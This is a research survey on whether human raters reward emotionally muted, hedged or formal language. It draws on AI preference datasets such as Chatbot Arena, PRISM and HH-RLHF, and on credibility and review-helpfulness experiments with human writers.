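# Do human raters reward emotionally muted language?

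## What muted language is and how ratings are collected

Muted language is text that is low in expressed emotion, hedged, formal, or some mix of these. A rater, here, is anyone who scores texts or chooses between them. Raters include jurors judging witnesses, patients judging health advice, and a growing number of people, paid and unpaid, who compare answers written by AI systems.

Whether raters systematically favour muted text matters because developers train AI systems on raters' choices, so a preference for one tone can shape how those systems write. The question has no single answer because "muted" covers three properties that need not occur together, and different studies ask raters different questions. For example, people voting on AI answers often prefer warm and confident text, while raters in some credibility experiments favour neutral wording.

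### Three properties under one word

Affect is the emotion expressed in the wording. It has two dimensions. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to excited. An angry complaint is unpleasant and excited. A note of condolence can be sad but calm, so a calm text can still be emotional. A text is low in affect when its valence is close to neutral and its arousal is low.

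Hedging is wording that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "may", "probably" or "I am not sure". Its opposite is assertive wording. A refusal to answer is not hedging, because it makes no claim to weaken.

Register is the level of formality of a text, from slang to official prose.

These properties vary independently. Suppose someone writes, "I twisted my ankle yesterday. It's swollen but I can walk on it. Is it broken?" The four possible answers below are all in the same everyday register.

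| | Assertive | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | This is a sprain, not a fracture. Rest the ankle and keep it raised for two days. | This is probably a sprain, though a small fracture is possible. It may help to rest the ankle and keep it raised for two days. |
| Emotional | Oh no, that sounds so painful! But good news: this is a sprain, not a fracture! Rest that poor ankle and keep it raised for two days! | Oh no, that sounds so painful! I really hope it's just a sprain, and it probably is, but I'm worried it could be a small fracture. Maybe rest that poor ankle and keep it raised for two days? |

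Register can change without affecting how calm or assertive a statement is. "Yep, sprain. Feet up for two days" and "The injury is a sprain; the patient should rest and elevate the limb for 48 hours" are both calm and assertive, but the first is casual and the second is formal.

In the table, the emotional versions give the same diagnosis as the calm ones, but the hedged versions change the diagnosis by allowing for a fracture. Nobody can rule out a fracture from two lines of text, so the hedged answers are more accurate. A rater may prefer them for that accuracy or for their tone.

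A judge who reads out a guilty verdict uses formal words and shows little emotion, but does not hedge. A parent who writes to a night nurse, "please, I think something might be wrong with her breathing, maybe it's nothing, I'm so scared", is emotional and informal, and hedges in almost every clause. An index of mutedness that added up formality, lack of emotion and hedging would put both somewhere in the middle and hide most of the differences between them.

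Some research tools do measure these properties separately. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) starts with pairs of AI answers that people have already voted on. For each of 40 traits, an AI model picks the answer that shows the trait more, and the software measures how closely those picks match the human votes. Expressing emotion, using formal language, making confident statements and acknowledging limitations or uncertainty are separate traits on the list. The result is a correlation, and Findeis and colleagues state that it cannot establish what caused a vote.

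Even people find some of these traits hard to label. Two of the researchers went through 101 pairs by hand. When both thought a trait applied, they agreed on which answer showed it more in 88% of cases, on average. But they agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether politeness or confidence applied at all.

Other tools produce features that combine several traits. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) automatically finds recurring differences between paired answers instead of starting from a list, then uses a language model to describe each difference. One of the resulting features, a "neutral, formal tone" that avoids inflammatory or partisan language, mixes emotional tone with formality. Another combines expressing uncertainty with deflecting the question. If raters rate answers with that second feature lower, it is unclear whether they dislike hedges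 or dislike getting no answer.

### What raters judge

Researchers ask raters for at least four different judgments. Overall preference is a choice of the better text, with no reason given. Helpfulness is how well a text serves the person who asked. Perceived credibility is how believable readers find a message or its author, whether or not the message is true. Agreement is whether readers share the view the text expresses.

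The same wording can raise one of these ratings and lower another. Raters might prefer the emotional, assertive answer about the ankle overall because it is kind, but find it less credible because it does not sound like a clinician. They might find the calm, hedged answer more credible but less helpful, since it leaves the reader unsure what is wrong. A reader who is already convinced that the ankle is broken could find the calm, assertive answer clear and professional and still disagree with it.

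Instructions often blur these judgments. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to choose the "more helpful and honest" response, which combines two judgments in one choice. They told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers that contained non-functional web links. Ratings that were supposed to cover honesty therefore depended partly on how an answer looked.

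Scoring one text is also a different task from choosing between two, because the rater has to compare it with a standard held in memory instead of with another text on the screen. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both kinds of judgment on the same answers. People scored each answer from 1 to 7 in one task, and in the other they picked the better of two answers or called them equal. The researchers then converted the scores into choices, so that an answer scored 5 beats one scored 4.

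With human raters, the two methods disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. Raters probably reversed themselves less often than that, because a tie under one method and a winner under the other counts as a disagreement, and about 80% of scores were in the top three points of the scale, where ties are likely. But raters also seemed to look for different things under each method. They gave denser answers higher scores when they read them alone, and cared more about accuracy when they compared two. Their judgment of tone could shift in a similar way, since an enthusiastic answer may seem normal by itself but overdone next to a plain one.

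The standard in a rater's memory also changes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". A "both are bad" vote is an absolute judgment because it compares the answers with what the visitor finds acceptable. The researchers looked only at models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average base of 17.1%. Among votes for one answer over the other, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

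Scores from different years are therefore hard to compare when studying tone. Choices between two answers are easier to compare across years, but they don't show whether either answer was good.

### How a comparison becomes training data

Most developers train on choices of this kind, called pairwise comparisons, in which a rater judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The win rate of a kind of response is the share of comparisons it wins. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA recently collected such comparisons, in enough detail to follow the process from start to finish.

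The researchers took prompts from archives of real conversations between people and chatbots. For each prompt, two models from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. Three to five annotators independently read each pair. They either marked their preference on a six-step scale, from "first answer much better" to "second answer much better" with no middle option, or declared that neither answer was valid. Each annotator also explained their choice in one or two sentences. They could search the internet to check claims but could not use AI tools.

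Next, the researchers dropped every pair that even one annotator had called invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three judgments closest to each other, dropped the pair if those three were still far apart, and otherwise averaged them. They kept tied pairs in the public release, which has just over 40,000 pairs, but excluded them from training.

This kind of cleaning makes the labels more consistent, but it can discard evidence about tone. Wang and colleagues read a large disagreement as a sign that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. If some annotators love a warm answer and others find it cloying, cleaning may well remove the pair from the dataset.

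Developers then usually discard the strength of each preference as well, keeping only the prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on this kind of training, that the chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, and that sometimes both are wrong.

These pairs train a reward model, which scores responses and gives higher scores to the kinds that raters chose. Finally, the chatbot is trained by having it write answers, scoring them with the reward model, and making high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that the score reduces helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste to one number.

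Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the ones its raters express. If both answers in every pair are calm, the votes can't show whether raters prefer emotional language, however strongly they feel about it. How researchers generate the answers therefore matters as much as the instructions they give raters.

### The main public datasets

Much of the evidence on AI answers comes from a handful of public collections.

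- HH-RLHF: Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, hired crowdworkers who chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. Depending on the task, they chose the more helpful and honest reply or, when trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The workers mostly decided for themselves what these words meant.
- Chatbot Arena, now called Arena: Volunteers type any prompt they like, vote on two anonymous answers, and learn the models' names afterwards. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairwise votes because a consistent grading rubric is hard to set for so many people. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the total at more than 3 million votes.
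- PRISM: Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 paid participants, born in 75 countries, many of whose conversations were about values or controversies. Participants rated up to four answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what a good answer is. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words, so that length would not sway the ratings.
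- MultiPref: Two experts with a relevant graduate degree and two crowdworkers judge each pair, from a pool of 227 annotators. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), they record separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and say how strong their preference is.
- Community Alignment: Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose among four answers. The instructions, headed "Personal Opinion Only", told them to ignore what the company or other people might value.
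- Reddit votes: The Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs comments that people wrote under the same Reddit post, and treats upvotes as the rating. Voters follow no research instructions. A prompt for an AI judge in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes upvotes as a response to helpfulness and relevance, or to how interesting and entertaining a comment is. Movva and colleagues keep only pairs in which the winner has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser.

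PRISM is more useful than Community Alignment for questions about tone. PRISM's opening answers come from 21 different models, and Movva and colleagues find that they differ a good deal in style, tone and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues prompted a single model to write answers that represent diverse values. Those answers differ more in topic and content, while their style stays fairly constant, so the dataset is less useful for studying emotion or formality.

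Raters also differ in whether they wrote the prompts themselves. On Chatbot Arena and in PRISM, people judge answers to their own questions. MultiPref takes its prompts from earlier datasets, so its annotators judge answers to other people's questions. A person with a swollen ankle may want some sympathy along with the diagnosis, while a stranger paid to grade the same answer may not care whether it offers any. Whether the same person should write the prompt and label the answers is one of the open questions Lambert lists.

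The data behind the leading commercial models are mostly private. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists to annotate data, even though they have the strongest models. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. Labs also rarely publish the detailed instructions they give annotators. OpenAI published one set in 2022, for its InstructGPT model, but later deleted it, and Lambert recovered a copy. Outsiders who want to know which tone the labs' annotators rewarded have to infer it from public datasets or from the way the finished models write.

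## Emotional tone in people's votes on AI answers

Public votes on AI answers show no general preference for emotionally muted language. When two answers differ in emotion, Chatbot Arena visitors and MultiPref annotators choose the more emotional one more than half the time. PRISM participants choose it about half the time, although they favour friendly and empathetic answers. All this evidence is correlational. Emotional answers can also differ from calm ones in length, quality and willingness to help, so the win rates may overstate how much people care about tone itself.

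### Win rates by tone on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, published an analysis of tone and user votes on the site. Newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and the researchers wanted to know whether this helped the newer models rank higher on the leaderboard.

They had an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each conversation and give the chatbot's side of it one of five labels.

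| Label | Tone it covers |
|---|---|
| Very positive | Extremely enthusiastic, excited, very cheerful |
| Positive | Friendly, supportive, slightly cheerful |
| Neutral | Calm, factual, with minimal emotion |
| Negative | Slightly dismissive, mildly critical or frustrated |
| Very negative | Angry, sarcastic, strongly dismissive |

The classifier's instructions were to judge only the chatbot's wording and ignore how happy or sad the subject was. A factual account of a plane crash should therefore count as neutral, and a cheerful explanation of tax law as positive.

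"Neutral" here is close to low affect. The other labels mix valence with arousal, because both ends of the scale describe excited language and the middle describes calm language. A note of condolence has no obvious place on the scale because it is emotional but calm.

Very positive answers won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones and 78% of those with negative ones. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena took this as support for the idea that people tend to prefer emotional expression, pleasant or unpleasant, to dry factual text.

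Very negative answers may succeed more because of what people ask for. Some visitors ask the chatbot to "roast me", and Arena suggests that they prefer answers that play along to answers that deflect. If so, they are voting for the answer that follows their instructions, and the calm answer may lose because it refuses.

Refusals could distort the other win rates too. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request had a larger effect on Chatbot Arena votes than any other feature they identified, lowering the predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. If the classifier labels polite refusals "neutral" and curt ones "negative", refusals lower the win rates for both labels. Raters would then appear to dislike calm text partly because some of it didn't answer their request.

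Raw win rates also combine the effect of an answer's tone with the effect of the model's strength. If the strongest models are cheerful, cheerful answers will win more often even if voters don't care about cheerfulness. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) introduced a way to separate the effects of style and model strength, measuring style by length and formatting. The 2025 analysis extends this method to tone.

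The method is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that model A beats model B from a sum:

P(A wins) = σ(βA − βB + γz)

Here β is a model's strength, z is a difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much that difference matters to voters. Each style feature adds its own γz term. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives 50% and a sum of 0.5 gives about 62%. The regression finds the values of β and γ that best fit all the votes. Without the style terms, this is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard way to compute the leaderboard's scores.

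For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore gives 0.33 when the answers are 40 and 20 tokens long, but only 0.02 when they are 520 and 500. Li and colleagues found that length mattered far more to voters than headings, bold text or lists.

The 2025 version added controls for the number of emojis and the tone label. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. The shifts reflect all the controls together, including length and formatting, so they don't show how much tone alone helped or hurt each model.

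Arena also ran the regression without the formatting features, leaving only emojis and tone. Positive tone still had a strong positive effect, and neutral and negative tones had a penalty. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the effects of omitted style features can show up as effects of tone.

Li and colleagues note that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation, so whether to control for tone is a judgment call. If someone writes that their dog has died, sympathy may be part of a good answer, but a leaderboard that controls for tone would adjust for it as mere style.

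### Small strengths and large win rates

On a scale from −1 to 1, Findeis and colleagues report a score for "expresses more emotion" of 0.04 in MultiPref, 0.02 in Chatbot Arena and 0.00 in PRISM. These scores can't be compared directly with a win rate of 64% because they measure something different.

The score, which they call strength, is the product of two numbers:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the AI labeller picks one answer as showing the trait more, instead of choosing both or neither. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far the labeller's picks agree with the human votes beyond chance. Because the labeller gets the two answers in random order, chance agreement is 50%, and κ is twice the win rate minus one. The answer with more of the trait wins half the time when κ is 0 and every time when κ is 1.

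In MultiPref, emotion has a relevance of 0.10 and a κ of 0.44. This means that about 1,000 of every 10,000 pairs differ in emotion, and the more emotional answer wins 72% of those, or 720 to 280. Strength is that lead of 440 as a share of all 10,000 pairs, including the 9,000 in which the labeller found no difference in emotion. That share is 4.4%, which gives a strength of 0.04.

By the same calculation, the more emotional answer wins about 58% of the relevant pairs in Chatbot Arena, where relevance is 0.11, and 50% in PRISM, where it is 0.15. The win rates in this table come from the published values of κ and count only pairs that differ in the trait, with strength in brackets. Dividing the rounded strengths by relevance instead gives slightly different win rates of 70%, 59% and 50%.

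| Answer with more of the trait | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses emotion | 72% (0.04) | 58% (0.02) | 50% (0.00) |
| Friendly tone | 71% (0.12) | 53% (0.02) | 62% (0.09) |
| Empathetic to the user | 73% (0.10) | 54% (0.02) | 64% (0.10) |
| Enthusiastic tone | 73% (0.09) | 59% (0.03) | 56% (0.02) |
| Optimistic | 70% (0.05) | 58% (0.02) | 64% (0.06) |

In MultiPref, 96% of pairs differ in how wordy the answers are, and the wordier answer wins about 68% of those pairs. That win rate is slightly lower than the one for emotion, but length has a strength of 0.34, about eight times that of emotion. Emotion can explain few votes overall because few pairs differ in it. Where pairs do differ in emotion, that difference predicts MultiPref votes about as well as a difference in length does.

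Participants in PRISM favoured friendlier and more empathetic answers, but not answers that expressed more emotion. An answer can be kind without being emotional, for instance by acknowledging that a decision is hard and then calmly laying out the options. PRISM's topics may also have affected the votes, since an emotional answer to a controversial question could look like taking sides.

MultiPref's annotators favoured all five traits more than Chatbot Arena's visitors did, which is a little surprising because the annotators were judging answers to other people's questions. However, the two datasets contain different prompts and different models' answers, so comparing them doesn't cleanly test which group prefers warmth more.

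The Chatbot Arena column also looks weak next to the 64% that very positive answers scored against neutral ones on the same site. One reason is that the 64% comes from answers far apart on the tone scale, while Findeis and colleagues count any pair in which the labeller notices a difference. Their sample is also older, covering June to August 2024, before the release of Grok-3 and the other expressive models that prompted the 2025 analysis.

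### Features found without a list

Movva and colleagues find the differences between answers automatically, in four steps:

1. They convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few building blocks, called features. It has 32 features for each dataset but uses only about four per pair, which pushes each feature towards one recognisable difference, such as the use of emojis.
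3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words. Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop descriptions that don't match the feature.
4. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the vote from the feature and the difference in word count. This gives the change in predicted win rate when the feature is stronger in one answer than in the other, at equal length.

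An effect of +10 percentage points therefore means the answer with more of the feature wins about 55% of the time and the other answer about 45%.

Movva and colleagues also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. Tone probably matters less for those, so their results describe the conversations where tone is most likely to affect votes.

To compare datasets, an AI judge labeled 10,000 pairs from each one for a dozen general features. One feature was an informal, expressive tone with jokes, exclamations and emojis. Chatbot Arena's visitors strongly preferred this tone, but PRISM's participants disliked it, and it affected their ratings more than any other feature in the comparison. Flippant jokes in place of advice raised an answer's predicted win rate on Chatbot Arena and Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF.

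The expressive-tone feature combines emotion with informality, so it does not show which one PRISM's participants disliked. Findeis and colleagues scored the two separately, and their results suggest it was informality, since more casual answers tended to lose in PRISM while more emotional ones won about as often as they lost.

People also differ in whether they want emotional support in place of advice:

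- PRISM: Answers that offered generic emotional support instead of practical advice gained 7 points.
- Reddit: Comments that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance gained 10 points. Upvotes may reward a good story as much as the encouragement.
- HH-RLHF: Crowdworkers leaned the other way. Substantive advice gained 6 points over brief, enthusiastic affirmation.
- Community Alignment: Direct, practical suggestions gained 36 points, one of the largest effects in the dataset. Answers that focused on emotions, empathy and mental well-being lost 5. The latter feature concerns what an answer discusses more than how it sounds.

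The smaller effects here are weak evidence. In PRISM, for example, Movva and colleagues could distinguish the effects of only 13 of 23 features from chance.

The short descriptions can also mislead. In PRISM, a feature described as a neutral, impersonal tone that avoids first-person opinions gained 5 points, while another described as avoiding personal opinions and using a neutral, informational tone lost 8. The two descriptions are almost the same, so at least one must miss what its feature captures. Movva and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading the underlying examples.

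How well a neutral tone scores also depends on what it is compared with. In HH-RLHF, a "neutral, non-profane tone" gained 14 points, but the comparison was with swearing, not warmth. In the same dataset, answers that avoided expressing emotions or moral judgments lost 5 points. The crowdworkers may well have disliked abuse while mildly preferring some emotion.

### Joy and anger in HH-RLHF

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, sorted the chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF by their main emotional tone. Joy was the most common tone in both groups. The chosen responses had slightly more joy and love, and the rejected ones slightly more anger.

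Chosen and rejected responses barely differed in tone. The correlation between a response's sentiment score, which runs from −1 to 1, and whether the crowdworker chose it was about 0.017. Most scores were close to one end of the scale or the other. If responses were split evenly between the two ends, this correlation would mean that about 51% of chosen responses and 49% of rejected ones were positive. Politeness markers had a correlation of about −0.007, which is effectively zero. Oprea and Bâra write at one point that tone plays a "meaningful role" in preferences, but their correlation does not support that for tone on its own.

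But the analysis may understate the preference. Chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and the paper's examples print the whole conversation in both columns. This suggests the researchers scored entire conversations, not just the final replies. Both conversations in a pair are usually identical until the last reply, so most of the compared text would have been the same. An angry user would also make both versions look angry, no matter how calm the chatbot was.

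Votes in HH-RLHF are hard to explain with simple features. Movva and colleagues compared their features' predictions of votes with those of a reward model trained on the full text. On Chatbot Arena, the features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over chance. On HH-RLHF they achieved only 30%, so the features on tone and content described above leave most of what drove the crowdworkers' choices unexplained.

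### Other explanations for the votes

A friendly opening or a few words of encouragement make an answer longer, and people tend to vote for longer answers. The longer answer won about 58% of relevant pairs in Chatbot Arena and 64% in PRISM. In some of those comparisons, the more empathetic or enthusiastic answer won about as often.

Some models are also wordier and warmer than others. Findeis and colleagues compared several models with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much wordier than GPT-4o, and also friendlier and more enthusiastic. GPT-5.1 was much terser and less friendly. But terser models are not always less friendly, since GPT-5.3 was terser than GPT-4o and slightly friendlier.

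Findeis and colleagues did not control for length in their win rates, so some of the preference for warmth in their table could be a preference for longer answers. Emotional support still gained votes in PRISM when Movva and colleagues controlled for length.

Warm answers may simply be better. Arena acknowledges that positive tone could go along with quality in ways its regression doesn't account for. The regression gives each model a single strength, but models do better on some questions than on others. A chatbot may sound upbeat when it can solve someone's problem and flat or apologetic when it can't. Voters who cared only about getting their problem solved would then appear to prefer cheerful text.

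Most of these studies use AI models to judge tone, and the labels for emotion are among the less well tested. Findeis and colleagues compared their labeller with human judgments on ten traits, but expressing emotion was not one of them, and the closest was politeness.

A second AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also repeated the comparisons with GPT-4o. On expressing emotion, Gemini 2.5 Pro's strength score was 0.05 with the original labeller, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.39 with Claude Haiku. GPT-5.3's was 0.01 with the original labeller and 0.30 with Claude Haiku. Strength can't be higher than relevance, so Claude Haiku must have found a difference in emotion in at least 39% of the pairs involving Gemini 2.5 Pro.

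The figures for human votes use only the original labeller, which may detect only obvious emotion. If so, that partly explains why it found that emotion differed in just 10 to 15% of pairs. Voters might have weaker preferences, or none, about the subtler differences it missed.

One trait of an answer could also affect how an AI labeller judges another. Findeis and colleagues raise this possibility for factual accuracy, which their labeller tended to find in the same answers as confidence and length. The same could happen with warmth if the labeller mistakes thoroughness for care.

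The answers in these datasets contain little anger, fear or grief, because chatbots rarely express them. Pairs that differed in how much they reinforced the user's anger made up about 1% of PRISM and even less of the other two datasets. Emojis differed in only 1 to 2% of pairs. A "more emotional" answer is therefore probably more cheerful or sympathetic, and the votes can't show whether people would prefer an answer that expresses fear or grief to a calm one.

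Votes on the few hostile answers went in opposite directions in the two datasets. On Chatbot Arena, one answer was more offensive than the other in only 70 of 10,000 pairs, and the more offensive one won about 87% of those. In MultiPref, the more offensive answer lost about 85% of the time. The Chatbot Arena result fits the "roast me" explanation, since visitors there can ask for insults. It is weak evidence of how people react to hostility they did not ask for.

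An experiment could rule out most of these explanations by giving raters two versions of the same answer that differ only in warmth. In 2024, Li and colleagues named randomised trials as a next step for studying length and formatting, and the same approach would work for tone. The two versions would need the same facts, advice and degree of hedging. Length is harder to match, because warmth usually takes extra words. Researchers could add neutral filler to the calm version, but raters may dislike filler, which would make warmth look more popular than it is. Cutting information from the warm version would mean raters were judging content as well as tone. Researchers could avoid both padding and cutting by testing several versions of each answer, with warmth and length varied separately.

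## Emotional tone and the credibility of a human writer

Researchers have changed the tone of texts by human writers while keeping the facts the same, and some of these experiments give the strongest evidence that raters reward emotionally muted language. In two German studies, readers found health forum posts less credible when the author sounded enthusiastic or praised the evidence heavily.

Other experiments had the opposite result. Readers find emotional film reviews more helpful than unemotional ones, and people tend to believe a distressed rape complainant more than a composed one. The effect of emotion seems to depend on what raters expect from that person in that setting and what they conclude about the person's motives and thinking.

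### Enthusiasm and praise in a health forum

*Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* (König and Jucks, 2019) showed 270 German university students two posts from an online health forum. In the first, a woman asked for a short introduction to functional magnetic resonance imaging, which maps brain activity by measuring blood flow. In the second, a man explained the technology and described a study in which algorithms used brain scans to work out what people were watching.

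Each student saw one of four versions of Becker's reply, in which he worked for either a university institute or an industry lobby group and wrote either neutrally or enthusiastically. The enthusiastic text contained the whole neutral text plus nine additions, including "I think the topic is fascinating!", "a simple and ingenious method!" and "simply groundbreaking!"

Enthusiasm made Becker seem less trustworthy, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. On scales from 1 to 7, the credibility of his message fell from 5.11 to 4.48 and his perceived expertise from 5.44 to 4.90. Ratings of how manipulative he seemed changed the most, rising from 2.70 to 3.85.

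However, the additions change more than the emotional tone. In the English translation they total about 85 words, making the post nearly a quarter longer. Each contains "I", "me" or "my", so the enthusiastic Becker also talks much more about himself. Some also make new claims that a reader can doubt, such as that a result is groundbreaking. Students may have disliked the padding, the self-reference or the hype rather than the emotion.

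A second experiment largely avoids the first two problems. For *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility* (2020), König and Jucks recruited 242 students. This time a mother asked whether a drug works for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), because a doctor had offered to prescribe it to her son. Becker replied that earlier studies had contradicted each other but that a recent one had convinced him. In the positive version, he called that study "magnificent" and "really outstanding", and its statistical analysis "first-class". The additions total only about a dozen words, and none refers to Becker himself.

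Message credibility was 3.75 for the neutral post and 3.24 for the positive one. To compare this gap with gaps in other studies, it helps to divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings varied among people who read the same kind of post. The result is called Cohen's d:

d = (3.75 − 3.24) / 1.195 ≈ 0.43

If the credibility ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the neutral post would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the positive post about 62% of the time. The same calculation for the 2019 experiment gives a d of 0.55, or about 65%. These effects are similar in size to the 64% win rate of very positive over neutral answers on Chatbot Arena, but in the opposite direction. The comparison is rough because nobody in the experiments saw both posts.

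The table gives d for each rating, calculated from the published means. A minus sign means the emotional version scored lower. Differences marked with an asterisk could easily be due to chance.

| Rating | Enthusiastic post (2019) | Positive post (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Message credibility | −0.55 | −0.43 |
| Author seems manipulative | +0.96 | +0.57 |
| Author's expertise | −0.50 | −0.19* |
| Author's integrity | −0.26 | −0.43 |
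| Author's benevolence | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Author's likability | not reported | −0.15* |
| Agreement that the drug works | not asked | +0.11* |

Readers of the positive post trusted Becker less, but the last two rows show that they didn't clearly like him less and were no less inclined to agree with him about the drug. A writer can therefore seem less credible without being less persuasive.

The 2020 experiment is ambiguous too, because Becker's adjectives praise the evidence and so make his claims stronger as well as warmer. A reader who objects to "first-class" may be objecting to an overclaim rather than to the warmth. Students also rated the neutral post's enthusiasm at 3.63 out of 7, compared with 5.97 for the positive post, so König and Jucks suggest the experiment may have compared moderate enthusiasm with extreme enthusiasm. They think one or two positive adjectives might read as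 sincere belief, while eight read like an advertisement.

The same two researchers ran both experiments, each of which used a single exchange. The students were mostly women in their early twenties. König and Jucks also mention a study in which listeners found a podcast host more trustworthy when he was enthusiastic, so the penalty may not extend to speech or teaching.

Still, students in both experiments reacted most strongly on the question of manipulation, and they had some reason to connect emotion with an attempt to persuade. *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language* (Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren, 2018) reports that people used more emotional words when asked to write a persuasive review, even for products that rarely stir any emotion. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Use Emotion to Persuade, Even When It Could Backfire* describes one of the studies, with 1,285 participants.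 In it, Rocklage points out that people might instead cut emotion from their writing to seem reasonable.

### Films, blenders and exclamation marks

Consumer reviews are useful for studying emotion because large numbers of readers judge them, usually by clicking a button to say whether a review was helpful. In this research, emotion sometimes improves a review's ratings and sometimes lowers them.

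Rocklage and Fazio, in *The Enhancing vs. Backfiring Effects of Positive Emotion in Consumer Reviews*, separate how emotional a word is from how positive it is. "Exciting" and "smart" are both very positive, but only "exciting" suggests much feeling. They analysed 46,832 positive Amazon reviews using a word list that scores both qualities. Some reviews were for things people buy for pleasure, such as films and novels, and the others were for practical products, such as software and power tools.

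An increase of one standard deviation in emotional language raised the share of "helpful" votes by 1.2 percentage points for reviews of the pleasurable products and lowered it by 2.2 points for reviews of the practical ones. Both figures are adjusted for the positivity of the words, the star rating, and the length and age of the review.

Rocklage and Fazio then ran an experiment in which 298 people each read one review and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 7. Emotional reviews scored higher than less emotional ones for films and music (4.81 versus 4.27), but lower for microwaves and blenders (4.45 versus 5.03).

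The result for films may partly reflect odd wording. The emotional review called a film "amazing" and "enjoyable", while its counterpart called the film "perfect" and "beneficial to watch", which few people would say. But in another experiment, which kept the product the same, 200 people judged single adjectives from reviews of a hotel. Emotional adjectives were slightly more helpful to people who imagined a holiday there, and slightly less helpful to people who only needed a bed for the night during a car trip.

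Readers who discount an emotional review of a blender may be ignoring some evidence that the reviewer was satisfied. In the Amazon data, reviewers who used more emotional language also gave slightly higher star ratings, for both kinds of product.

The amount of emotion also matters. Yin, Bond and Zhang (2017), in *Keep Your Cool or Let It Out*, studied arousal in 414,336 reviews from Apple's App Store. Their software looked up each word in a dictionary that scores arousal from 1 to 3 ("walk" scores 2.1 and "run" 2.8) and averaged the scores. They then estimated how the number of helpful votes depends on arousal, a, with other features of the review held constant:

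log(expected helpful votes) = 2.979a − 0.883a² + other terms

Because the squared term is negative, the curve rises, peaks and then falls. The peak is at 2.979 / (2 × 0.883), or about 1.69. The average review scored 1.68, so it already had about the most helpful level of arousal.

The curve is also quite flat near its peak. By this formula, a review two standard deviations from the best level would get only about 5% fewer helpful votes. But the software ignores exclamation marks and capital letters, so it probably misses much of the arousal that readers notice.

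Yin and colleagues tested punctuation directly with 157 students, who rated reviews of an app on a nine-point scale. The wording was the same at all three levels of arousal:

- Low arousal: Reviews without exclamation marks scored 6.61 for helpfulness.
- Moderate arousal: Reviews with two exclamation marks scored 6.56.
- High arousal: Reviews with eight exclamation marks and five words in capitals scored 5.53.

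All of these reviews included a short statement of feeling, such as "I am pleased". A version without it scored 6.10, lower than the low-arousal version but higher than the one full of capitals. These readers preferred a calmly stated feeling to none. The version full of capitals may have scored lower partly because capitals and rows of exclamation marks are informal as well as excited.

In an earlier experiment with 81 students, the researchers varied words as well as punctuation. Helpfulness ratings rose from 5.01 at low arousal to 5.63 at moderate arousal, then fell to 5.34 at high arousal, although chance could explain the final drop. Extreme arousal brought no benefit in these studies, but their results differ on whether some excitement is better than none.

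Yin and colleagues attribute the curve to how much effort readers think the reviewer made. A little excitement suggests that the reviewer cared enough to write something thoughtful, while a lot suggests gushing or venting. In both experiments, the students' ratings of the reviewer's effort followed the same curve and statistically accounted for at least part of the differences in helpfulness.

### Anxiety, anger and influence

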